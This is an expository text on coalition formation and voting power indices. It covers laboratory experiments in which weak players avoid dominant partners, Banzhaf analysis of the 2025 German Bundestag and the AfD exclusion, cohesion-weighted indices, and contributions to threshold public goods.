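
In the Nottingham experiments, players used a single vote to agree on both a coalition and how it would divide the prize. Outside the laboratory, people often form a coalition first and divide the proceeds later. A weak member then has to consider both whether the coalition can win and how much power each partner would have inside it.

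In *Too Big to Prevail* (2021), Ke, Morath and colleagues studied this problem at Wuhan University in China. When players divided the winnings only after forming a coalition, a strong player with 9 votes earned much less than one with 7, although both had the same Banzhaf index.

### Two extra votes that change nothing

Four players have 48 points to divide. The strong player has 7 or 9 votes, and the three weak players have 4 each. A coalition needs more than half of the votes, so the two versions are [10; 7, 4, 4, 4] and [11; 9, 4, 4, 4].

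The same coalitions win in both versions. The strong player can win with any one weak player, and the three weak players can win together with 12 votes. No player can win alone, and two weak players fall short with 8 votes.

The strong player has a swing when one or two of the weak players vote "yes", which happens in six of the eight ways they can vote. A weak player has a swing when, of the other three players, only the strong one votes "yes" or only the two weak ones do. The players thus have 6, 2, 2 and 2 swings, so their Banzhaf indices are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the same figures.

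### Power inside the winning coalition

When the players form a winning coalition before dividing the prize, only its members vote on the split. A split takes effect if everyone who receives something votes for it and these members together hold more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. Members with enough votes can therefore leave a partner with nothing.

A strong player with 7 votes and a weak partner with 4 have 11 votes together. A decision needs two thirds of these, or 7⅓, so neither can decide alone and each can block the other. If the strong player has 9 votes instead, the pair has 13 and the threshold is 8⅔. The strong player can then decide alone, which makes it a dictator inside the pair and the weak partner a dummy.

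The table gives the Banzhaf index inside each possible coalition. Where two vote requirements appear, the first is for a strong player with 7 votes and the second for one with 9.

| Winning coalition | Votes needed for a split | Strong player | Each weak player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player with 7 votes, one weak | 8 of 11 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Strong player with 9 votes, one weak | 9 of 13 | 1 | 0 |
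| Strong player, two weak | 11 of 15 or 12 of 17 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| Three weak | 9 of 12 | – | 1/3 |
| All four | 13 of 19 or 15 of 21 | 2/5 | 1/5 |

Suppose members expect shares in line with these figures. A weak player can then expect a third of the prize in a coalition with the other two weak players, because all three must agree on the split. With a strong partner, a weak player can expect half if the partner has 7 votes and nothing if the partner has 9. Weak players should therefore join a strong player with 7 votes, who would then always be in the winning coalition, and avoid one with 9, who would never be in it.

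Ke and colleagues derive this prediction from the Shapley–Shubik index, which gives the same figures for the pairs and the three weak players. They also assume that players consider only minimal winning coalitions. Even under these assumptions, weak players might join a strong one with 9 votes because they fear that the other weak players will not cooperate. But the coalition of three weak players is the only one that no group of players would gain by leaving together.

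The experiment used a two-thirds rule so that the strong player would be a dictator in a pair only with more than twice the weak partner's votes, which here means more than 8. Under simple majority, a strong player with 7 votes would also have been a dictator in a pair.

### Who joined whom

Each of the 240 participants was in one of six treatments, which combined the two vote totals with three procedures. Under the *binding* procedure, players proposed a coalition and a split together. Under the *delayed* procedure, they proposed only a coalition and voted on the split afterwards. The third procedure was also delayed, but players could attach written messages to their proposals.

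All four players made proposals at the same time, and each then chose one of the proposals that included them. A proposal passed if everyone it included chose it. After each failed attempt, the game had a 5% chance of ending with nothing for anyone. Each treatment had 40 participants, who played 15 rounds in changing groups and roles, giving 150 games per treatment.

| Procedure | Strong player's votes | Pairs with the strong player | Three weak players | Strong player's average share of the prize | Each weak player's average share |
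|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 7 | 86.4% | 13.6% | 57% | 14% |
| Binding | 9 | 94.5% | 4.1% | 64% | 12% |
| Delayed | 7 | 89.1% | 6.8% | 48% | 17% |
| Delayed | 9 | 37.0% | 50.7% | 32% | 23% |
| Delayed, with messages | 7 | 90.7% | 8.7% | 56% | 15% |
| Delayed, with messages | 9 | 35.4% | 59.9% | 25% | 25% |

When the split was binding, the two extra votes made no significant difference to the strong player, who earned somewhat more than the 50% that both indices predict. Snyder and colleagues' theory of competition for partners predicts only 40%, because the game has the same winning coalitions as [3; 2, 1, 1, 1]. Within pairs, the weak partner received about a third of the prize, which is what the other two weak players could have offered. The strong player evidently had to match that share but not exceed it.

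When the split was delayed, a strong player with 7 votes still found a partner almost every time. But the partner could now block a split, and received 49% of the prize on average. Because both members had this veto, 9 of the 147 coalitions broke down before they agreed on a split. The strong player's average share was lower than under the binding procedure, but the difference could be due to chance.

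A delayed split was far worse for a strong player with 9 votes. Pairs fell from 94.5% of coalitions to 37%, and the strong player's average share fell from 64% to 32%. Under the delayed procedure, a player with 9 votes would have done better with 7. The Banzhaf index for all four players does not reflect this, because the extra votes matter only after a coalition has formed.

Although the weak players avoided the strong player, the strong player earned at least as much as they did on average. With 9 votes and a delayed split, the strong player belonged to 49% of the coalitions and each weak player to 73%, but the strong player still earned more on average. When players could send messages, strong and weak players earned the same. Having 9 votes was a disadvantage compared with having 7, but it was not a disadvantage compared with having 4.

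Strong players with 9 votes suggested a coalition of all four players in 27% of their first proposals, compared with 3% when the split was binding. In such a coalition, the strong player needed two partners to approve a split and so could not dictate it. Weak players rarely proposed a coalition of four, perhaps because they could expect a third of the prize without the strong player. In the few coalitions of four that formed, weak players received a quarter each.

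The weak players' caution was justified, but dictators were more generous than in theory. Weak partners of a strong player with 9 votes received 26% of the prize on average, instead of the predicted zero. The strong player offered nothing in 43% of these pairs, so weak partners in the rest averaged about 46%. Joining a dictator was therefore risky, but the average return was not far below the third of the prize that each weak player could get by joining the other weak players. This may be why more than a third of the coalitions were pairs with the strong player. Participants' stated willingness to take risks did not explain why other weak players avoided such pairs.

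### Promises that partners could not enforce

Strong players with 9 votes had reason to promise a generous split, but promises did not help. The share of pairs stayed at about 35%. Among those who stated a split and then formed a pair, 55% later proposed less for their partner than they had promised. In their messages, strong players with 9 votes asked on average to keep 49% of the prize, but they later proposed to keep 70%.

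Players with 7 votes were no more honest. In pairs, 61% of them offered their partners less than they had promised. But the partners could refuse, so a broken promise was less dangerous. On average, the strong players asked for 55% in their messages and 63% in their proposals, and their weak partners received 38%.

Ke and colleagues use a simple model to show how much a promise must offer when some people lie. Suppose that a fraction α of strong players keep their word and the rest take everything. A promise to give the partner a share x is then worth αx on average. The partner can get 1/3 from the other weak players, so joining makes sense only if

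αx ≥ 1/3.

If two thirds of strong players are honest, they must promise their partners half of the prize. If only a third are honest, they must promise all of it, and below that no promise is enough. In the pairs with a strong player who had 9 votes, 45% of those who stated a split kept to it. By this formula, the strong players would have had to promise their partners about 74% of the prize to be credible, but they offered only about half. The formula overstates the share needed in this experiment, because some of those who broke their promises still gave their partners something.

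Promises from weak players had more effect. When the strong player had 7 votes, weak players competed to be chosen by offering to accept less than half. The weak member of a pair received 49% without messages and 38% with them. The strong player could safely believe such offers, because a partner who broke one could not impose a worse split without the strong player's consent.

The experiment made it easy to lie because the groups changed after every round and nobody could build a reputation. Parties that expect to negotiate again have more reason to keep their word. The evidence on broken promises by strong players with 9 votes also comes from only 38 messages in pairs.

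Outside the laboratory, a constitution can make promises more credible. Ke and colleagues compare Puerto Rico, where voters supported becoming a US state in 2012 and 2017, with Taiwan, which has resisted unification with China. They argue that the US Constitution protects small states, while the Chinese government cannot credibly guarantee Taiwan's autonomy. The comparison illustrates the argument but does not test it, because the two cases differ in many other ways.

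### Coalitions that purge their own members

In the Wuhan experiment, a dictator could take a partner's share of the prize. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) considers what happens when strong members can expel their partners. Its theory concerns politics without enforceable agreements, for example among the leaders of a military government.

Each person in the model has some amount of power, such as a number of guns. A group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else. Members with more than half of that group's power can then eliminate the rest of the group, and so on. When the eliminations stop, the remaining members divide all the resources in proportion to their power. A coalition is *self-enforcing* if no smaller group within it both has enough power to take over and would itself be safe from further eliminations.

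A pair is self-enforcing only if both members have exactly the same power. Otherwise the stronger one has more than half of the pair's power and can eliminate the other. A coalition of three can last, however, because the pairs within it are unstable. Suppose that A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. Knowing this, the weaker one refuses, and all three stay together.

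A fourth person, D, then enters with a power of 10. D cannot defeat the other three, who have 12 together, but is stronger than any two of them. D would therefore dominate any coalition of three that D joined. A, B and C can trust one another more than they can trust D, so they eliminate D, the most powerful person.

Sometimes a group eliminates its weakest person rather than its strongest. If four people have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three weakest cannot form a stable coalition against the strongest, because the person with 7 would dominate the other two. The only self-enforcing coalition of three is the people with 4, 7 and 10, who eliminate the person with 2.

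Acemoglu and colleagues point out that people may therefore want to give up some of their guns to be accepted into a coalition. In the example with A, B and C, D would have to drop below C's power of 5. If D kept only 4.5, A and B would prefer D to C, because the coalition would have less total power and their shares would be larger. D would then get 39% of the resources instead of nothing.

A stricter majority rule can make the ruling coalition smaller. If an elimination requires more than two thirds of the power, B and C can still eliminate A, because they have 9 of the 12 units. But neither can then eliminate the other, so the pair is safe. The Wuhan rule similarly protected a weak player whose strong partner had 7 votes.

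The experiment supports the theory's central idea that people avoid partners who could later overpower them. But the theory also assumes that strong members always use their power, and more than half of the dictators in Wuhan left their partner something.

### The strongest of three

Decades earlier, psychologists had observed people in groups of three avoiding the strongest player. In *Strength-is-Weakness Revisited*, Wissink (2021) traces the idea to the sociologist Theodore Caplow, who argued in 1956 that two weaker members might unite to avoid domination by the third.

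Vinacke and Arkoff tested this in 1957 with a board game. Three players raced along a track, each moving by the roll of a die multiplied by their own weight. The player with the highest weight would win if everyone played alone, but any two players could combine their weights, beat the third and share the points. In games with weights of 4-3-2 or 3-2-2, the strongest player belonged to only 30% of the coalitions, while the other two belonged to 81% and 86%. If players had chosen partners at random, each would have belonged to two thirds.

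This result cannot have the same cause as the one in Wuhan. Vinacke and Gullickson (1963), in *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions*, used the same kind of game with children and teenagers. Players had to agree on a division when they formed a coalition and could not break the agreement during the game, so a strong partner could not exploit a weak one later.

Uniting against the strongest player also seems to depend on age. In the games with weights of 4, 3 and 2, 14 of the 20 groups of seven- and eight-year-olds formed no alliance in at least one of four games, compared with 7 of the 20 groups of 14- to 16-year-olds.

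Once the three players had to find a partner, they all had the same Banzhaf index, because any two of them could win. Their different weights affected only how strong they looked. In a 1978 experiment with groups of five, Murnighan found that players left out those with more resources only when all five could be in the same number of winning coalitions. Players whose extra resources gave them more possible winning coalitions joined coalitions more often. The binding treatments in Wuhan fit this pattern, because the strong player had three times the power of a weak one and nearly always found a partner.

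Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021), in *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, repeated the three-person experiment with larger samples and real payments. Three landowners had 4, 3 and 2 acres, and any two could sell their land together for €100,000. The two smaller landowners formed 35 of the 52 coalitions among students and 52 of the 80 among people recruited online. The largest landowner was in only 33% and 35% of the coalitions. (The study's text gives 19% for the students, but its own counts imply 33%.)

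The likely reason is that people correctly expect larger landowners to ask for more. In their first offers, the largest asked to keep about 60% of the money and the smallest about 42%. Most of the smallest landowners had already approached the middle one before they saw any offers. In the two experiments together, the largest landowner joined a coalition in 20 of the 32 groups where their first offer was better than the middle landowner's, but in only 8 of the 28 groups where the two offers were equally good.

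The effect may weaken with experience. In a 1960 experiment, Kelley and Arrowood had groups play the board game 10 to 70 times. The two weaker players favoured each other in the first three games, but by the last three, all pairs were about equally common. The Nottingham students, who played ten rounds, also did not put the strongest player at a disadvantage in the equal game. The landowners in Wissink and colleagues' experiment bargained over only one sale.

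How players obtained their resources also matters. *Strength-is-weakness* (2023) reports experiments with 915 groups of three, in which the players had 4, 3 and 2 units of resources. The strongest player joined coalitions less often when the resources had been assigned by chance. Others were more willing to include that player when the players had earned their resources, whether or not the payoff also depended on those resources.

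## The German Bundestag after the 2025 election: seats, power and the choice of partners

The weak players in Wuhan avoided a partner who might exploit them. Political parties also reject partners because of their views, and one such refusal can change every other party's bargaining position. After the February 2025 election, one party held almost a quarter of the seats in the Bundestag, the German parliament, and none of the other large parties would govern with it.

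### Seats and swings

The Federal Returning Officer's *2025 Bundestag election* (2025) gives the final result for all 630 seats. The conservative CDU won 164 and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, won 44. According to the Bundestag, the two form a single parliamentary group of 208. The SSW, a party of national minorities, has one seat. Electing a chancellor normally takes a majority of all members, or 316 votes.

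There are five minimal winning coalitions:

- CDU/CSU and AfD, with 360 seats
- CDU/CSU and SPD, with 328
- CDU/CSU, Greens and Left, with 357
- AfD, SPD and Greens, with 357
- AfD, SPD and Left, with 336.

The next table leaves the SSW out of the count of coalitions, so the other four parties can divide in 16 ways.

| Party | Seats | Share of seats | Swings (of 16) | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
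| CDU/CSU (conservative) | 208 | 33.0% | 10 | 10/26 = 38.5% |
| AfD (far right) | 152 | 24.1% | 6 | 6/26 = 23.1% |
| SPD (centre left) | 120 | 19.0% | 6 | 6/26 = 23.1% |
| Greens | 85 | 13.5% | 2 | 2/26 = 7.7% |
| Left | 64 | 10.2% | 2 | 2/26 = 7.7% |
| SSW | 1 | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |

The SSW would have a swing only if a coalition of other parties had exactly 315 seats. Pitz and Ferraz (2026) point out in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* that the largest losing coalition of the other five parties has only 301 seats, so the SSW is a dummy.

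The AfD and the SPD have equal power, although the AfD has 32 more seats. The extra seats make no difference because no combination of the CDU/CSU, the Greens and the Left has between 164 and 195 seats, the range in which adding the AfD would produce a majority but adding the SPD would not.

### When nobody will govern with the AfD

The index treats a majority of the CDU/CSU and the AfD like any other. But the FES, a foundation close to the SPD, notes that the CDU/CSU had already ruled out that coalition, the only two-party alternative to one with the SPD. One way to represent this refusal is to assume that the AfD votes "no" on everything. The game for the other parties is then [316; 208, 120, 85, 64], and only two minimal winning coalitions remain: the CDU/CSU with the SPD, and the CDU/CSU with the Greens and the Left.

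The CDU/CSU now belongs to every winning coalition and is therefore a veto player. It has five swings, the SPD has three, and the Greens and the Left have one each. Their indices are 5/10, 3/10, 1/10 and 1/10.

All four shares have grown, but none of these parties decides votes more often than before. The CDU/CSU had ten swings out of 16 and now has five out of eight, so its Banzhaf measure is still 0.625. The other three parties' measures are also unchanged. In this Bundestag, whenever a group of parties lacks a majority, the remaining parties have one. A party that is critical for one combination of the other parties' votes is therefore also critical when they all reverse their votes. So exactly half of each party's swings occur when the AfD votes "no", and fixing the AfD's vote does not change the party's chance of being critical.

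Coleman's two measures show what does change.

| Party | Power to prevent: AfD free to vote either way | Power to prevent: AfD always votes "no" | Power to initiate: AfD free to vote either way | Power to initiate: AfD always votes "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 0.63 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| SPD | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Greens, Left (each) | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Every remaining party becomes better at blocking proposals and worse at getting them passed, because the share of divisions that produce a majority falls from 50% to 31%.

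The refusal also means that the SPD can no longer threaten to form a majority with the AfD and the Greens without the CDU/CSU. The CDU/CSU can no longer threaten to turn to the AfD, and its only majority without the SPD requires both the Greens and the Left. The CDU resolved in 2018 to reject coalitions with the Left as well as with the AfD. If the Left also votes "no" on everything, the CDU/CSU and the SPD are both veto players with an index of 1/2 each, and the Greens become a dummy.

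The core, which gives everything to veto players, changes in the same way. With the AfD alone excluded, the CDU/CSU is the only veto player and should receive the whole prize. Once the Left is excluded too, any division of the prize between the CDU/CSU and the SPD is in the core. The CDU therefore gave up its best bargaining argument against the SPD by also refusing to work with the Left.

Constitutional amendments need two thirds of the members, or 420 votes. If every party might vote with any other, the CDU/CSU and the AfD each have an index of 30%, and the SPD, the Greens and the Left have 13% each. But if the AfD always votes "no", the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Greens have only 413 votes together and need the Left, so each of the four has a veto and an index of 25%. The AfD's refusal, which raises the CDU/CSU's share on ordinary decisions, therefore lowers it on amendments and nearly doubles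 the Left's.

Treating the AfD as a permanent "no" is a simplification. The AfD can still vote for other parties' proposals even if none of them will govern with it. In January 2025, before the election, a CDU/CSU motion on migration passed with AfD votes. The calculation therefore fits the formation of a government better than individual votes.

### Two parties that need each other

The CDU/CSU and the SPD formed a government in May 2025 under the CDU's leader, Friedrich Merz. They had a majority only because the BSW, a new left-wing party, won 4.981% of the vote, just short of the 5% needed to enter parliament. With the BSW in the Bundestag, the two partners would have had about 310 seats and would have needed a third party.

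The index also treats each party as a single voter, which makes their majority of 12 look more secure than it was. In the first ballot for chancellor, Merz received 310 votes, six too few, so at least 18 members of his coalition did not vote for him. He won the second ballot later that day.

The CDU received the chancellorship and seven other cabinet posts, counting the head of the Chancellery as a minister. The CSU received three ministries and the SPD seven, including finance and defence. When Merz reshuffled the cabinet in July 2026, the posts named in Xinhua's *Germany's Merz announces cabinet reshuffle* (2026) stayed with the CDU.

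The American sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1961 that people who form a coalition expect to share its gains in proportion to the resources they bring. Political scientists apply this idea to governments as *Gamson's law*, under which each party receives ministries in proportion to the seats it contributes. The SPD contributed 120 of the coalition's 328 seats, or 36.6%, and received seven of 18 posts, or 38.9%.

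The next table compares this prediction with several others.

| Basis of the prediction | SPD's share | SPD's posts out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Seats contributed (Gamson's law) | 36.6% | 6.6 |
| Banzhaf index, compared with the CDU/CSU's | 37.5% | 6.8 |
| Smallest voting weights | 40% | 7.2 |
| Equal power of two partners | 50% | 9 |
| Bargaining, with the CDU/CSU as proposer | 22% | 4.0 |
| Actual result | 38.9% | 7 |

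The third row uses the smallest whole numbers that produce the same winning coalitions, as in Snyder and colleagues' theory. These are [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1], which gives the CDU/CSU three votes and the SPD two. The first three predictions round to seven posts, so we cannot tell from this government which is right. The Banzhaf ratio is the same whether or not the AfD is excluded, since 10 to 6 equals 5 to 3.

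The case counts against an equal split because the alternatives to an agreement were worse for the SPD than for the CDU/CSU. The CDU/CSU could try to lead a minority government, while the SPD, the Greens and the Left together had only 269 seats. An equal split would follow if only the power to break up the coalition mattered, since either partner can end its majority by leaving.

Counting all posts equally also ignores differences in their importance. The chancellorship is worth more than any ministry. If it is excluded, the SPD has seven of the remaining 17 posts, slightly further above its proportional share, now 6.2, than before.

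The smaller parties received slightly more posts than their share of seats would have given them. A proportional split would have given the CDU nine posts, the SPD 6.6 and the CSU 2.4, but they received eight, seven and three. This small gain is typical of coalition governments, although here rounding could account for most of it.

### How the coalition has fared

The partners' power over policy may be closer to an equal split than to their shares of the cabinet. In 2026 they fought over a rule that lets people with 45 years of pension contributions retire up to two years early without losing any of their pension. The CDU wanted to curb the rule, while the SPD wanted to protect it. Löwe reports in *Zoff bei Schwarz-Rot eskaliert* (2026) that the SPD's labour minister circulated a pension bill on 27 November without the CDU/CSU's agreement. The CDU/CSU accused him of breaking his predecessor's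 promise to abolish the rule.

Four days later the partners agreed to reduce the two years to one, between 2030 and 2047, according to The Straits Times' *German coalition agrees to scale back early retirement option, sources say* (2026). This is halfway between keeping the rule and abolishing it. They had not yet agreed on the rest of the pension reform. One compromise is weak evidence, but it is consistent with two parties that can each block a bill. Like the strong player with 7 votes in Ke and colleagues' experiment, the CDU/CSU could not impose a split on its partner.

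The partners do not trust each other, even though they need each other. In October 2026 they planned a crisis meeting, and *Regierung am Ende*, a German news report, described new elections as possible as early as February. The Irish Times' *Germany's political centre is not holding. It is turning on itself* (2026) describes both parties as losing support and accusing each other of flirting with extremists. The coalition was still in office at the start of December.

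The refusal to work with the AfD has also come under strain in Saxony-Anhalt. In October 2026 its parliament elected the first AfD speaker of any German state parliament. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Brandmauer gefallen* (2026) reports that four of his votes came from members outside the AfD and the BSW. The CDU then announced that it would leave the chamber when the AfD's candidate stood for state premier in December, according to Deutschlandfunk's *CDU will Plenarsaal verlassen* (2026). If a vote requires only a majority of the votes cast, opponents who leave instead of voting "no" make it easier to win.

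### Why seats predict ministries so well

The German result fits a broad pattern. Browne and Franklin (1973), in *Aspects of Coalition Payoffs in European Parliamentary Democracies*, found that a party's share of ministries rose almost one for one with its share of the coalition's seats. Small parties received slightly more than their proportional share and large ones slightly less. Warwick and Druckman (2006), in *The Portfolio Allocation Paradox*, took into account that some ministries matter more than others and still found a close relationship between seats and ministries.

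The paradox in their title is that standard bargaining theory predicts a different division. In the model that the Nottingham experimenters used, the CDU/CSU as proposer would have needed to offer the SPD only about 22% of the prize, keeping 14 of the 18 posts for itself. Snyder and colleagues predict proportional payoffs, but only as an average over many negotiations in which different parties propose. In a single government, the proposer should still have a large advantage, but in most governments it does not.

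In Snyder and colleagues' model, small members gain an advantage from sometimes being the proposer. This could explain why small parties do well, but it is hard to apply to the CSU, which had no realistic prospect of leading a government. A simpler explanation is that ministries come in whole numbers and every partner expects at least one.

Power indices have generally predicted the division of ministries less well than seats have. This is unsurprising, because an index for the whole parliament counts many coalitions that never form. An index for the coalition alone gives all partners in a minimal winning coalition equal power, however many seats they bring, because each is indispensable. Parties may also divide ministries in proportion to seats because that rule is easy to agree on. Everyone can see the seat numbers, and a partner that receives its proportional share has little reason to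 feel cheated. Gamson's law would then reflect a convention about fairness more than the partners' power.

### Agreements made before the vote

The CDU and the CSU are separate parties with a standing agreement to act together. If they voted independently, the game would be [316; 164, 152, 120, 85, 64, 44, 1], and the AfD would be as powerful as the CDU.

| Party | Banzhaf measure if CDU and CSU vote separately | Banzhaf measure with a joint group |
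|---|---|---|
| CDU | 0.500 | 0.625 (joint) |
| CSU | 0.125 | |
| AfD | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| SPD | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Greens, Left (each) | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The joint group's measure equals the sum of its two members' measures, as the rule for annexation requires. The agreement reduces the AfD's power by a quarter and does not change the power of the other parties.

In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen devised a way to include such agreements, which he called *a priori unions*. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues describe it as bargaining on two levels. Each union first acts as a single player in the whole body. Its members then divide what the union has won, and each member's claim depends on what that member could achieve with the other unions if some of its own partners stayed out. Owen's model does not allow part of one union to join with part of another. He first applied the model to the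 Shapley–Shubik index, and later work extended it to the Banzhaf index.

Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues' own version considers only the winning coalitions with the fewest members, at both levels. If the governing coalition is treated as a union, it wins alone, and the division of power inside it depends on whether the CDU and the CSU count as one party or two. If they count as one, the CDU/CSU and the SPD have 1/2 each. If they count as two, each of the three parties has 1/3, because the CDU and the SPD have only 284 seats without the CSU, too few for a majority. Neither result resembles the actual division of posts.

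### Weighting coalitions by how likely they are

A union is either in force or not, but most parties are neither firm allies nor sworn enemies. Pitz and Ferraz therefore give every coalition S a *cohesion* κ(S), a number that is higher when its members fit together better. In their cohesion-weighted Banzhaf value, the probability that party i joins coalition S is

pᵢ(S) = κ(S ∪ {i})ᵇ / Σ κ(T ∪ {i})ᵇ,

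where the sum runs over all coalitions T without i, and b sets how strongly cohesion matters. A party's value is the sum of pᵢ(S) over its swings. If all coalitions are equally cohesive, this is the ordinary Banzhaf measure. Dividing by the total for all parties, with b = 1, gives the index.

Pitz and Ferraz set κ to 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the coalition's most left-wing and most right-wing members on a scale from 0 to 10. A party alone has a cohesion of 1. One of their examples is the Bundestag elected in 1980, in which any two of the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the liberal FDP had a majority. They place the CDU/CSU at 7, the SPD at 3 and the FDP at 5.5. The FDP's cohesion is then 0.40 with the CDU/CSU, 0.29 with the SPD and 0.20 with both. It has a swing when it joins either party alone, so its value is

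(0.40 + 0.29) / (1 + 0.40 + 0.29 + 0.20) = 0.36.

With the same calculation for the other two parties, the indices are 37% for the FDP, 34% for the CDU/CSU and 29% for the SPD. Pitz and Ferraz place the FDP at 6.5 after its move to the right in 1982. The SPD's index then falls to 24%, although the seats are unchanged. That year the FDP left its coalition with the SPD and formed one with the CDU/CSU.

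The example illustrates the method but hardly tests it, because Pitz and Ferraz chose the positions knowing what had happened. Even their earlier position for the FDP is closer to the CDU/CSU than to the SPD, its coalition partner at the time.

For the 2025 Bundestag, they report only a version based on the Shapley–Shubik index. Applying their Banzhaf formula to the same party positions, from a 2019 expert survey, gives the following indices.

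| Party | Ordinary index | AfD excluded | Weighted by cohesion | Weighted, AfD excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 38.5% | 50% | 42.0% | 55.7% |
| AfD | 23.1% | 0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| SPD | 23.1% | 30% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Greens | 7.7% | 10% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Left | 7.7% | 10% | 6.7% | 8.5% |

In the third column the SPD is weaker than the AfD, although it is closer to the CDU/CSU. This is because the SPD is also close to the Greens. A coalition of the two is very cohesive, so the formula makes it likely, but it has no majority and gives the SPD no swing. The AfD has no comparably close partner. It would be odd to conclude from this that a party loses power by having a natural ally. The Shapley–Shubik version gives losing coalitions like that of the SPD and the Greens less weight and puts the SPD slightly ahead of the AfD, with 22.9% to 22.2%.

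With the AfD excluded and distance playing no part, Pitz and Ferraz report Shapley–Shubik values of 52% for the CDU/CSU and 30% for the SPD. They describe this as the index of the reduced game, but the index of the four-party game is 58% for the CDU/CSU and 25% for the SPD. The figures differ because their formula keeps the weights for a five-party game when only four parties can take part.

Pitz and Ferraz prove that any index that satisfies their axioms must have this form, and they checked the proof by computer. But one of the axioms already requires probabilities to depend on cohesion in exactly this way, so the theorem makes the assumption explicit without giving an independent reason to accept it.

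A more basic objection is that the method mixes the voting rule with current politics. Felsenthal and Machover want an index to ignore opinions so that people can use it to judge a constitution, and cohesion brings opinions back in. If the CDU dropped its refusal to work with the AfD, every party's index would change even though the rule stayed the same. The method is therefore unsuitable for a court or a treaty conference. The objection matters less when describing parties' bargaining positions after a particular election, as long as the cohesion figures are sound. Pitz and Ferraz concede that they take cohesion as given, although parties choose their positions strategically. A party can declare a partner unacceptable to win voters, or soften its refusal to gain an alternative in negotiations.

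The results also depend on which parties count as a single player. In the French National Assembly elected in 2024, a majority requires 289 of 577 votes. Pitz and Ferraz first treat the left-wing alliance as one bloc and exclude it and the far-right National Rally. The other groups have 243 seats, so they cannot form a majority and every index is zero. Pitz and Ferraz then separate the radical party La France Insoumise from the rest of the left and exclude only that party and the National Rally. The remaining groups have 367 seats, and the moderate left becomes the most powerful of them, with an index of 38%.

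## Common projects: what powerful members contribute and approve

The students in Nottingham and the parties in the Bundestag were dividing a prize, so a member the others needed could ask for a larger share. Groups also have to pay for things that benefit everyone, such as a flood barrier or a shared laboratory. For these projects, a member the others need may pay more often than they do and gain less.

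Economists call such a project a *threshold public good*. It succeeds only if enough members contribute, and everyone then benefits, including members who paid nothing. Members who benefit without paying are *free-riding*. The project can be treated as a simple game in which members pay instead of voting "yes", so swings and vetoes have the same meaning as before.

### The cost of being indispensable

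Suppose a project is worth 1 to each of three members. It succeeds if member 1 and at least one of the other two contribute 0.36 each. All three decide at the same time whether to contribute, and nobody gets a refund if the project fails. The winning coalitions are the same as in [8; 6, 3, 2], so member 1 is a veto player with a Banzhaf index of 3/5.

A payment benefits the member who makes it only if it decides whether the project succeeds. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being decisive is more than 0.36, the cost divided by the benefit. In a *mixed equilibrium*, members decide at random whether to pay, and nobody could do better by paying more or less often. Each member's chance of being decisive must then be exactly 0.36.

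Let p be the probability that member 1 pays, and r the probability that each of the others pays.

- Member 1 is decisive when at least one of the others pays. Therefore 1 − (1 − r)² = 0.36, which gives r = 0.2.
- Member 2 is decisive when member 1 pays and member 3 does not. Therefore p × (1 − 0.2) = 0.36, which gives p = 0.45. The same holds for member 3.

Member 1 contributes more than twice as often as the other two members because their contributions are useless without member 1's. If member 1 contributed only 20% of the time, neither of the others would have a reason to contribute.

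Member 1 also gains less. Since members are indifferent between paying and not paying, their expected gain equals what they would get by not paying. For member 1 this is 0, because member 1 has a veto and the project always fails unless member 1 pays. Members 2 and 3 can each free-ride if the other two members both pay. For member 2, the probability of this is 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09.

If all three members tossed fair coins to decide whether to pay, member 1 would be decisive three times as often as either of the others. In this equilibrium, the members adjust how often they pay, so all three are decisive equally often. The game also has other equilibria.

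| Equilibrium | Probability of paying (members 1, 2, 3) | Expected gain (members 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Member 1 and one partner always pay | 1, 1, 0 | 0.64, 0.64, 1 |
| Member 1 always pays, the others sometimes | 1, 0.64, 0.64 | 0.51, 0.64, 0.64 |
| All three sometimes pay | 0.45, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0.09, 0.09 |
| Member 1 and one partner sometimes pay | 0.36, 0.36, 0 | 0, 0, 0.13 |

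Members 2 and 3 can swap roles in the second and last rows. Member 1 never gains more than anyone else. Everyone would be better off in the second or third equilibrium than in the fourth, but the members cannot agree in advance on which equilibrium to play.

### Veto players and tie-breakers in the laboratory

In *The flip side of power*, Bolle and Otto (2017) ask whether giving one member more power helps that member or the group. They compare three four-player games. The table counts swings among the eight ways the other three players can act.

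| Game | The project succeeds if | Powerful player's swings | Each ordinary player's swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | any three players pay | – | 3 |
| Tie-breaker | any three pay, or the tie-breaker and one other | 6 | 2 |
| Veto | the veto player and at least two others pay | 4 | 2 |

Bolle and Otto describe a veto player as more powerful than a tie-breaker. The tie-breaker scores higher on the Banzhaf measure, with 0.75 compared with the veto player's 0.50, because it needs only one partner. But the veto player scores higher on Coleman's power to prevent action, with 1 compared with the tie-breaker's 0.75.

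In the experiment, players started each round with 30 cents, could contribute 20 cents to the project, and received another 50 if it succeeded. If players with the same role behave alike, the best equilibrium in the tie-breaker game is for the three ordinary players to contribute and the tie-breaker to contribute nothing. The tie-breaker then gains 50 cents and the others gain 30 each. In the veto game, the best equilibrium is for the veto player to always contribute and the others to contribute about 72% of the time. The veto player then gains about 21 cents on average and the others about 26.

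The 208 participants played eight rounds of each game, in groups that changed every round. For half of them, contributing cost the powerful player three times as much as it cost an ordinary player.

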